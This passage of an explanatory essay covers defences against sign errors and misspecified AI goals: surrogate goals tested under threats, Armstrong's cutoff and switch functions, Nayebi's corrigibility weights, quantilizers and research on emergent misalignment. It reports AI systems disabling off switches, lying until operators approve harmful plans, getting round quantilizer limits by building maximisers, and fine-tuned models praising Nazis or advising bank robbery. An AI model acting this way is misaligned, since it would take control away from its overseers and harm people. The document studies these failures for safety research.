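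To look for side effects, the researchers created another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without any threat, such as in a bush fire. A model that had taken the surrogate goal too literally might go to great lengths to save the money. The table gives their rough estimates of how much each method changed the chance that a model would act to save the money.

| Method | Change in behaviour without a threat |
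|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The single prompt also caused other problems. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored much lower on some standard capability tests, apparently mainly because it refused more questions. GPT-4 scored about as well as before on those tests, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on capability scores.

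The three-step procedure probably has few side effects because it does not give the model a new goal. If the procedure detects no surrogate threat, the model answers the original question as usual. This is close to Baumann's dormant version, with the detection step as its trigger, and the trigger worked well in these short scenarios. But the models were already about two years old when the results appeared, and they made one decision at a time. The experiment did not test whether a more capable agent that planned over many steps would notice that somebody was rewriting its threats, or meet the same threat again by a route that bypassed the rewriting.

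It also had no real threatener. Every threat came from a fixed set of scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers filtered and corrected, so the results can't show whether another agent would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real business might answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one, but it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

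## Shaping the function so that minimising it is harmless

A decoy or a surrogate goal adds something to V. A designer could instead change the shape of V so that an AI that minimises it does little harm. Baumann quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking whether any utility function gives good outcomes when an AI maximises it without giving bad ones when an AI minimises it. Baumann thinks surrogate goals may be one answer, and he also likes a formula by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong.

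An AI that minimises a function seeks whatever outcome the function ranks lowest, so the designer has to choose that outcome. It is torment under V and meaningless paper under the decoy term. The designer could instead rank extinction and everything worse as equally lowest, or, as Armstrong suggests, rank an excellent world lowest.

A sign error reverses every preference, so an AI that prefers extinction to torment after the error must have preferred torment to extinction before it. Simply ranking extinction below torment would therefore not work. The designer's safest choice is to rank the two equally, unless some harmless outcome ranks below both.

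Armstrong and the others who proposed these ideas describe them briefly. The results for the 1,000-unit world follow from their formulas, but none of them published those results.

### A floor at extinction

The simplest change is to score every world at or below extinction as 0:

F = max(V, 0)

An AI that maximises F still puts all 1,000 units into flourishing. If a sign error makes it maximise −F, its best possible score is 0, which it gets from 1,000 paperclips, 1,000 units of torment or any mix of the two. It has no reason to prefer torment, but the goal doesn't rule it out.

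The floor has the same drawback as giving death and worse fates a single label. Under F, certain extinction scores 0 and the earlier gamble, a 1% chance of flourishing and a 99% chance of torment, scores 10, so the AI takes the gamble. An AI that maximised V would take such a gamble only if the chance of flourishing were above 91%, while one that maximised F would take it at any chance above zero.

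The AI can make such mistakes in less desperate choices too. Suppose that 600 units already support flourishing lives, and a new plan has a 70% chance of raising this to 1,000 and a 30% chance of turning everything into torment. Because F scores torment the same as extinction, the plan scores 700 under F, and the AI prefers it to leaving the world alone, even though it scores −2,300 under V.

Designers who are unsure of the value of extinction should err on the side of setting the floor too high. If they misjudge that value and set the floor at −500, an AI with a negated goal has to create at least 50 units of torment to reach its best score. If they set it at +100, extinction still ties for the best score, but an AI working properly has no incentive to preserve the last 100 units of flourishing.

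The floor also has to be in place before the error happens. Suppose programmers learn V from human labels that turn out to be reversed, and then apply the floor. The AI maximises max(−V, 0), so torment scores 10,000, and the floor's only effect is that extinction and flourishing both score 0. Reversing the sign of the torment term alone also makes torment score highest, because the AI then maximises max(f + 10t, 0).

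### Counting only happiness

Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay considers a more radical version. It compares three moral views as goals for an AI. Classical utilitarianism counts both happiness and suffering, and negative utilitarianism, in its strictest form, counts only suffering. In the 1,000-unit world these correspond to f − 10t and −10t. Both are lowest when every unit goes to torment, so switching from one to the other gives no protection in SignFlip. "Positive utilitarianism", which counts only happiness, does better. Its formula is

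P = f

If an AI's goal values flourishing but gives suffering no weight, a sign error would make the AI eliminate all flourishing but leave it indifferent between paperclips and torment. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for giving suffering no weight.

Unlike the goal with the floor, P contains no torment part whose sign could flip. It also resists threats better. If the agent demands 300 of the AI's 900 units and threatens to use its own 100 for torment, an AI with the goal V gives in if it thinks the threat has more than a 30% chance of being carried out. The floor raises that figure only to 33%, because 100 units of torment still cancel out all 900 units of flourishing. An AI with the goal P loses nothing if the agent makes torment, so it does not give in to this threat, though it would still respond to a threat to kill people.

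However, an AI that ignores torment will tolerate it as a by-product. Suppose it can produce either 900 units of flourishing and no torment, or 950 units of flourishing by running worker programs that amount to 50 units of torment. The second plan scores higher under P, but it scores 450 under V, against 900 for the first. The floor does not change that comparison.

Whether to leave suffering out therefore depends on how likely a sign error is and how much suffering the AI would otherwise prevent. In this example, if a negated P leads to paperclips, V is the better goal as long as the chance of a sign error is below about 4%. Tomasik makes a similar comparison. He assumes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Opposing suffering can prevent at most that millionth, so a chance of SignFlip above one in a million would outweigh the benefit. He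 calls the calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can research such questions, but is less sure that anyone should write it explicitly into an AI's goal.

Positive utilitarianism also gives no protection in MisconfiguredMinds, where the AI mistakes miserable minds for happy ones. Tomasik considers negative utilitarianism the safest of the three views here because it gives an AI no reason to create those minds.

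### Armstrong's cutoff against threats

Armstrong has proposed a floor for a different purpose, to limit extortion. He replaces a utility function V with max(V, z), where z is so low that V would fall below it only if another AI deliberately pushed it there. The value of V for human extinction is well above z.

Suppose that the AI and a hostile agent each control 500 units, z is −2,000, and the agent demands everything. If the AI refuses and the agent uses its units for torment, V is 500 − 5,000 = −4,500. Without the cutoff, the AI surrenders when it thinks the agent is more than 10% likely to carry out the threat. With the cutoff, it counts the result as only −2,000 and surrenders only when that probability exceeds 20%. The agent also gains nothing by threatening to use more than 250 units for torment, because 250 are enough to bring V down to −2,000. If it wants paperclips, it can use the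 other 250 units to make them.

This cutoff would be a poor defence against a sign error. An AI with a negated goal would need at least 200 units of torment to reach its best score, so the result would be −2,000 or worse. Armstrong's argument assumes that an AI is extremely unlikely to minimise V.

Readers of Armstrong's proposal questioned whether anyone could choose z reliably. One argued that very low values are common in natural circumstances, with no agent to bargain with. Another thought that an AI with a sound decision theory would find a defence at least as good on its own. Armstrong replied that nobody had such a theory yet, so he was suggesting stopgaps.

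He also sketched a version in which the score dips just below the cutoff. A threatener would aim for the dip, while the AI would still rank everything below it in the right order. If a designer moved the dip up to extinction, for example by scoring extinction at −1 and every worse world at V/20,000, the world of torment would score −0.5. A negated AI would then choose extinction, but an AI with no error would choose the world of torment over extinction, because negation reverses preferences.

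### An excellent world at both ends

Armstrong's answer to Miles avoids this problem by putting nothing bad at the bottom. Let B₁ and B₂ be two excellent worlds. The function is

G = 1 for B₁, −1 for B₂, and 0 for everything else

The worlds that maximise and minimise G could both have 1,000 units of flourishing and differ only in the colour of a flag. An AI that maximises G brings about the world with the green flag. After a sign error it brings about the one with the blue flag, and V is still 1,000. The designers have to describe two excellent worlds, but they don't have to tell the AI anything about fates worse than death.

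Armstrong adds that this depends on which probabilistic combinations of worlds the AI can create. If it can reach B₁ or B₂ with certainty, the function works. Otherwise the AI compares plans only by the chance of B₁ minus the chance of B₂, and gives no weight to what happens if neither comes about.

| Plan | Score under G | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 90% B₁, 10% a world with 999 flourishing | 0.90 | 999.9 |
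| 91% B₁, 9% a world of torment | 0.91 | 10 |
| Certainly 999 flourishing | 0 | 999 |
| 1% B₁, 99% a world of torment | 0.01 | −9,890 |

Given the first two plans, the AI chooses the one with a 9% risk of torment, because that plan raises the chance of B₁ by one percentage point. Given the last two, it gives up a nearly perfect world for a 1% chance of a perfect one. With the floor, the AI would choose correctly in both cases. A negated AI takes the same risks in pursuit of B₂, so the sign error is harmless only if success is certain, and no real plan is certain to succeed.

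### A switch that cancels the error

Armstrong describes another function as more useful. Let U be a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and let X be some trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The AI maximises

XU

Setting U = (V + 10,000)/11,000 fits V into the required range, so that flourishing scores 1, extinction about 0.91 and torment 0. An AI with no error sets X to 1 and fills the world with flourishing. If a sign error makes it maximise −XU, it sets X to −1, which cancels the minus sign, and again fills the world with flourishing. The same happens if the error negates only U.

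XU also handles risk better than the floor or G. While X stays at 1, U is V on a different scale, so the AI ranks gambles in the same order as V. Given a choice between certain extinction and a gamble with a 1% chance of flourishing and a 99% chance of torment, it chooses extinction, because extinction has an expected utility of 0.91 and the gamble has 0.01.

| Fault | What the AI maximises | X | Use of the 1,000 units | V |
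|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | XU | 1 | Flourishing | 1,000 |
| Whole product negated | −XU | −1 | Flourishing | 1,000 |
| U negated | X(−U) | −1 | Flourishing | 1,000 |
| U learned backwards | X(1 − U) | 1 | Torment | −10,000 |
| X stuck at −1 | −U | −1 | Torment | −10,000 |
| Product negated after X is fixed at 1 | −U | 1 | Torment | −10,000 |

The switch helps if the error produces −U, but not if it produces 1 − U. With −U, flourishing scores −1 and torment 0, so the AI can turn the −1 into a 1 by moving the switch. With 1 − U, flourishing scores 0 and torment 1, and moving the switch leaves flourishing at 0. Reversing the labels on a scale from 0 to 1 produces 1 − U, since a rating of 1 becomes a 0. Learning −V and then rescaling it to fit the range also produces 1 − U, as does dividing a loss of 1,000 − V by 11,000. The switch therefore corrects a sign error that happens after the rescaling,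 but not one that happens earlier.

If X gets stuck at −1, the AI seeks torment even though its code contains no mistake. Armstrong later suggested making X a historical fact, settled permanently about ten seconds after the AI is turned on. Nobody could then change X by accident or seize control of it. But if a sign error occurred after those ten seconds, the AI would maximise −U and nobody could change X to correct it, so the protection would cover only errors already present at the start.

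The range of U is just as important. If the designers used V itself in the product, the AI could get 1,000 from flourishing by setting X to 1, or 10,000 from torment by setting X to −1, and it would choose torment even without a fault. Rescaling prevents this only if the designers know how bad the worst outcome is. If the AI discovered a form of torment worth −50 per unit, U would be about −3.6 in a world full of it, and setting X to −1 would give a score of 3.6. The code should therefore replace any negative value of U with 0 instead of relying on an estimate of the worst case.

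### Would the AI keep these functions?

Yudkowsky objected that an AI would delete the decoy term from its successor's goal, and the same argument applies to XU. The AI would consider the harmless result of a sign error worse than the disastrous one, because it scores a flourishing world with X at −1 as −1 and a world of torment with X at 1 as 0.

Suppose the AI's successor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a sign error. If the successor keeps XU, the expected score is 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998. The AI can raise this to 0.999 by locking the switch at 1 and giving its successor the goal U alone. Expected V then falls from 1,000 to 989, because an error would now lead to torment. G has the same weakness, since the AI could raise its expected score by a similar amount by dropping the −1 for B₂.

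The floor and the happiness-only goal protect people less well, but they give the AI no such incentive, because they score extinction and torment equally.

### Which faults each shape covers

The table compares the four functions. The entries for G assume the AI uses its learned version of V to pick the two excellent worlds.

| Fault or situation | Floor, max(V, 0) | Happiness only, f | Two excellent worlds, G | Product, XU |
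|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole function negated | Extinction and torment tie | Extinction and torment tie | 1,000, if success is certain | 1,000, if X can still change |
| Labels reversed before shaping | −10,000 | Extinction and torment tie | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Torment part of V negated | −10,000 | No such part | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| "Happy" misdescribed | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| No fault, but a plan risks torment | Treats it as a risk of extinction | Treats it as a risk of extinction | Treats it as a risk of any other miss | Judges it as V does |

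One forum commenter tentatively suggested giving good outcomes more weight than bad ones, which helps when only the torment part of the goal changes sign. If the goal is f − 0.5t, where f is flourishing and t is torment, negating the torment part gives f + 0.5t, and the AI still prefers flourishing. Negating the whole goal would still lead to torment, so a designer would have to combine this weighting with one of the other shapes. Even without a sign error, the AI would choose a gamble between flourishing and torment over certain extinction whenever the chance of flourishing was above one in three.

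The floor and the switch can also be combined. If U = max(V, 0)/1,000, flourishing scores 1, and extinction and everything worse score 0. Negating the product is still harmless as long as the AI can move the switch. If X gets stuck at −1, or an error turns the finished U into 1 − U, extinction and torment get the same score, whereas with the earlier U the AI would have sought torment. However, the floor makes the AI accept bad gambles, and the AI still has a reason to lock the switch. An error that reverses V before the code applies the floor would still produce a world of torment.

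## Ranking separate goals and limiting how hard they are pursued

A floor, a decoy or a switch protects people from only some errors, while ranked goals and quantilizers are meant to limit the damage whatever is wrong with the goal. An AI with ranked goals puts safety rules, such as waiting for its operators' approval, ahead of its task. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in a trusted set instead of searching for the best possible action.

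### When a nearly right goal does harm

A goal that leaves something out can do harm even if its sign isn't reversed, as when a school judges its teaching by test scores alone. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth calls such a simplified measure a proxy and asks when maximising it makes things worse.

He adapts a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which represents the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a minimum level, and raising any of them uses limited resources. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy includes only some.

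An AI that maximises the proxy eventually pushes every omitted feature down to its lowest level, because while a feature is above that level, the AI can lower it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

In Neth's example, true value is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), but the proxy counts only happiness. Resources limit the AI to worlds where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The table shows one possible path from a world where x and y are both 3.

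| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All spare resources go to happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| The AI cuts beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| The AI cuts beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy works well at first, but by the last step the AI gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness, and the world is worse than it was at the start. If both features had started at 2, true value would have risen from 4 to 4.25.

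Neth gives a condition for each kind of failure. Maximising the proxy misses the best achievable world if that world keeps at least one feature the proxy omits above its minimum. It leaves the world worse than today's if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. He finds both conditions plausible when the omitted features matter a lot. But his results describe only where the process ends, not how soon the damage begins.

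The severity of the outcome depends on how low the omitted feature can go. If the proxy omits beauty, the worst result is a world without beauty, but if it omits freedom from suffering, the worst result is torment. The theorem applies to suffering when sparing minds from it takes resources, as with the worker programs that raised flourishing but caused some torment, but not when creating torment takes resources. In the basic 1,000-unit world, an AI that counts only flourishing creates no torment, because each unit of torment would mean one unit less of flourishing.

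One remedy is to change the proxy whenever it starts to fail. Neth objects that choosing the right replacement would require measuring the things people use proxies to avoid measuring. A more modest remedy is to stop the AI when things get worse. This works only if somebody notices the decline, which may come late or have another cause, and the AI lets people switch it off.

### Five goals in order of priority

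In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to guarantee that an AI will accept being switched off. Nayebi makes deference the first of the AI's five goals, whereas Potham and Harms made it the only overriding goal.

He models the problem as a game in which the AI has an action in mind and chooses one of three moves. It can disable its off switch and act, wait for a person to approve or refuse, or shut itself down. It can also send the person messages, and neither of them sees everything that matters. The AI maximises

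U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where each U is a separate score and each α is its weight. The weights in the table are an example.

| Part | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Waiting for approval, instead of acting or shutting down unasked | −1 or +1 | 80 |
| U₂, switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 40 |
| U₃, truthfulness | Making only true statements | −1 or +1 | 20 |
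| U₄, low impact | Leaving a list of other goals as achievable as before | −1 to 0 | 10 |
| U₅, task | Being useful | −B to B | 1 |

The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule. If c is the smallest impact above zero that the AI can have, Nayebi requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the right-hand sides are 26, 6 and 4, so the example weights satisfy all three.

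Nayebi's first theorem shows that, in a single round of this game, the AI's best policy is always to wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and have the least possible impact, and to pursue its task only within those limits. In the proof, the lowest possible score for waiting is 80 − 20 − 10 − 1 = 49, when the AI lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails completely at its task. The highest possible score for not waiting is −80 + 20 + 1 = −59, so waiting always scores at least 108 more. Similar comparisons give a margin of 28 for truthfulness and 3 for low impact.

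An AI that follows this policy can still do harm if the person approves everything. Nayebi gives an example where every approved action scores −2 and shutting down would have scored −1. To rule this out, he assumes that people refuse whenever they expect an action to turn out worse than shutting down, and that shutting down has an expected value of at least 0. Under these assumptions, the expected task score is never negative.

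### When the AI learns the five parts

In practice, an AI would have to learn these scores and would make mistakes. Let ε_model be the largest error in the total score and ε_plan the amount by which the AI's plan falls short of the best one. Nayebi's second theorem limits the probability that the AI fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact:

P(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_model)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

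The Δs are the three margins, here 108, 28 and 3, so the second bracket is about 0.38. If the plan is perfect and the total score is never off by more than 0.01, the AI fails at most 1.5% of the time.

That standard is demanding because the deference score has a weight of 80, so an error of 0.01 in that score alone changes the total by 0.8. The formula then gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. Nayebi's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, a kind of average, but the proof requires a limit on the worst error in any situation. A sign error is never small in this sense, because reversing the deference part changes the total by 160.

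A third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to AIs that create other AIs with the same five parts. It holds only if γ, the weight the AI gives the next round's score relative to this round's, is very small. Nayebi puts the limit on γ at a third in the best case, unless the designers also cap the rewards. His conditions seem to require less than a ninth, because the margin for low impact can't exceed α₄ but must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, and that sum is more than 4α₄. The limit on failures also weakens by a factor of roughly 1/γ with each extra round.

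In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate and acknowledges that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Reversing one part at a time

The theorems don't cover sign errors, but the weights show what one would do. Suppose the task score is V/10,000, so a world of flourishing scores 0.1 and a world of torment −1. As in the farmland example, 600 units already support flourishing lives and 400 lie idle. People approve only plans they believe will raise V. The low-impact part checks two things Nayebi gives as examples in the 2026 version: whether somebody can still switch the AI off and whether its values are unchanged.

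| Part reversed | What the AI does | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proposes using the idle units for flourishing, and waits | 1,000 |
| Task | Proposes torment, and people refuse | 600 |
| Low impact | Adds a rewrite of its own values to the flourishing plan | 1,000 at first |
| Truthfulness | Waits, but lies | 1,000 |
| Switch access | Waits | 1,000 |
| Deference | Shuts itself down | 600 |
| Truthfulness and task | Lies until people approve torment | −10,000 |
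| The whole sum | Disables the switch and creates torment | −10,000 |

A reversed task score can't outweigh any part ranked above it. The AI would gain about 1 point from torment but lose 160 by acting without approval. The AI still does whatever the other parts allow to raise its score, so it looks for the true statements most likely to persuade people to approve a terrible plan. Its operators' judgement then becomes the main protection. If truthfulness fails as well, the last obstacle is the low-impact part, and torment could pass both of that part's checks. Nayebi wants this part to include a diverse list of other goals, and a longer list might catch such a plan.

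Reversing deference means the AI never waits for approval, even when the goals ranked below deference favour waiting. In a single round this is harmless because the AI shuts down, which scores about 100. Acting scores only about 55 because it disables the switch. But if scoring stops once the AI is off, an AI that cares about later rounds nearly as much as the current one scores higher by acting repeatedly. It would pursue flourishing without permission if its task score were intact, or torment if that score were reversed too.

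Nayebi's conditions don't fully protect against a reversed U₂, the switch-access part. They leave out α₂, because a correct U₂ never rewards disabling the switch. To ensure that the AI still waits when U₂ is reversed, α₁ has to exceed α₂/2 + α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, which is 46 here. Setting α₁ to 41 would meet Nayebi's conditions but not this one.

The last row shows the most serious weakness. Although the parts are separate, the AI adds them into one number, so a single sign error after the addition reverses them all. Reversed labels could also reverse them all if all five parts were learned from one database. The result is torment only because this example puts V in the task score instead of a limited task such as making farmland.

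### Choosing from the better part of a trusted set

Nayebi's AI still searches for the highest total, so a mistake in the total can lead it to an extreme action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers to avoid this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one possible trusted set, in which actions are weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10% when q = 0.1. At q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser within the set.

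Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what remains so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The scaling multiplies each probability by 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this also holds for an action on the boundary, which the quantilizer may only partly include. Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is 0 or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

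Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted set, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee under the same limit on expected harm.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, but someone who searches as hard as possible for the best apple by a faulty standard might end up with the rotten one.

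Suppose that one action in a billion in the trusted set turns the whole world into torment. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer picks it with a probability of at most

0.000000001/0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. To see the effect on V, start again with 600 units of flourishing. The best 0.1% of the trusted actions raise V to 610, the worst 0.1% lower it to 590 apart from the one that causes torment, and the rest leave it unchanged.

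| Goal | V with a maximiser | Expected V with a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| V | 610 | 610 |
| A proxy that wrongly ranks the torment action first | −10,000 | 609.99 |
| −V | −10,000 | 589.99 |

The last row shows that a quantilizer with a negated utility function keeps the bound. The sign error makes it draw from the worst 0.1% of the trusted set instead of the best, but the scaling is the same, so it still picks the torment action only one time in a million. The proof doesn't depend on the utility function's sign or accuracy.

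The bound depends on D and q being right. If the harmful action made up one thousandth of the trusted set instead of one billionth, the bound would allow a probability of 1, and the negated quantilizer would pick that action every time. An error that set q close to 0 would also remove the protection. A designer can therefore worry less about the sign of the goal, but has to protect the trusted set and the sampling code.

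### Objections to quantilizers

The derivation assumes that h is never negative, but Carey considers a utility function that also misses some benefits. Suppose that 99.9% of trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the remaining 0.1% do hidden harm of 1,000, for an average net loss of 0.001. If the harmful actions rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 always picks one and loses 1,000, whereas multiplying the average loss by 1/q would give a limit of 1. Carey shows that when hidden benefits have no upper limit, plain imitation gives a better guarantee.

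He also tested quantilizers in three computer games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and an agent that maximised this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on human play had better true scores than the maximisers in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game with a theoretical guarantee.

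Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a quantilizer has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the torment action in each decision, it has about a 63% chance of picking it at least once in a million independent decisions. Plans with several steps can be worse. If a disaster takes three steps, each of which a person would take one time in a thousand, a person would take all three one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 that chooses each step separately could take all three with certainty. Drawing whole plans from the trusted set would restore the bound, but the designers would need a trusted set of whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

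The limit also makes a quantilizer less useful. If people would find a particular cure for a disease only once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 finds it at most once in a billion attempts. Finding it reliably would take a q of about one trillionth, and then the bound would no longer guarantee that the one-in-a-billion torment action is unlikely. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to jobs that people already do fairly well.

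Even then, somebody has to supply the trusted set. A set copied from human behaviour would include crimes and accidents, which a negated quantilizer would seek out. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis of power-seeking, but it uses a set in which every option is equally likely. Such a set contains no information about which actions are safe, so drawing at random from its top fraction offers little protection. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter considers training one an open problem.

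### Pressure to remove the limits

An AI with limits may have a reason to get round them. For example, a quantilizer could build a maximiser and hand its decisions over to it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if very few actions in the trusted set hand decisions to a maximiser. Such actions may be rare among people in general, but it is less clear that they are rare among engineers, who often solve problems by running an optimisation program. If one trusted action in a thousand does this, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might do it every time.

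Nayebi's check on whether the AI's values have changed discourages the AI from rewriting its five parts. However, the low-impact score averages its checks, so each one counts for less as the list grows. With 20 yes-or-no checks instead of two, c falls to 0.05 and α₄ has to exceed 40. Nayebi also proves that if somebody else rewrites the AI, no program can determine, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

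People may also remove the limits. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 usually improves the measured results at once, while the tenfold rise in the permitted harm may never show up in testing. A rule that set q automatically might make it harder to justify lowering q to improve performance. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilizers to agents that may receive false rewards, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

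## When the goal comes from training

All the designs so far require somebody to write a utility function, then add a decoy to it, put a floor under it or rank its parts. A language model has no such function. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then use examples and rewards to make it behave like a helpful assistant. Both stages adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can identify the ones that contain its goal. People have to infer the goal from the model's behavior.

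A sign error can still reverse the reward during training, as happened with GPT-2. But a finished model contains no written V that a sign error could negate, so separation has to be measured another way. The most practical measure is the smallest amount of further training that turns good conduct into bad.

### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that this distance can be very short. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but its answers on subjects unrelated to programming also changed. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call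 this effect emergent misalignment.

To measure emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it made sense but scored below 30 for alignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives their rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

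The researchers also trained two kinds of control model, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes. One kind learned from secure code. The other learned from the same sort of insecure code, but in its training examples the users said they wanted the code for teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the code itself seems to matter less than what secretly giving it to someone implies about the assistant.

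Later work weakens the evidence from the teaching control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found substantial misalignment when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the teaching versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. So the implied intention may not explain the effect in every model.

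The effect is well established. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly changed.

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtle errors in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

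Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number per answer, so it gives the model far less information than a written example of bad conduct. They suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has some representation of it.

### How small the change can be

Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which Turner and others looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. Even models with half a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, showed it. It also appeared after the simplest possible kind of adjustment to a single table of weights. Some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were intelligible.

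Training data can cause misalignment even when only part of it is bad. In Wang and colleagues' tests, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Data that looks harmless can also change a model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training on outdated bird names shifted the identity a model seemed to adopt.

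A model trained to write bad code can become misaligned in other subjects too. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, summarise an explanation by Soligo and others that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one subject, and is more stable. By this account, turning a good assistant into one that is bad at everything takes a smaller change than turning it into one that is bad only at code.

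Reversing the misalignment can also take little training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

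### Internal directions with a sign

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, prompt a model to write as an evil character and then as a harmless one. They average the activations in each case and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, v, is a persona vector. They can then steer the model by changing its activations h as it writes:

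h → h + c·v

The writing becomes more evil when c is positive and less evil when it is negative. The sign of c is perhaps a language model's closest equivalent to the minus sign that turns V into −V.

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

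Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding one of them produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. Steering could also reduce a misaligned model's rate of such answers to about 1%. Features chosen at random had almost no effect, so the effect was not just from disrupting the model. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant could cause misalignment, and those that caused the most were not always good at suppressing it.

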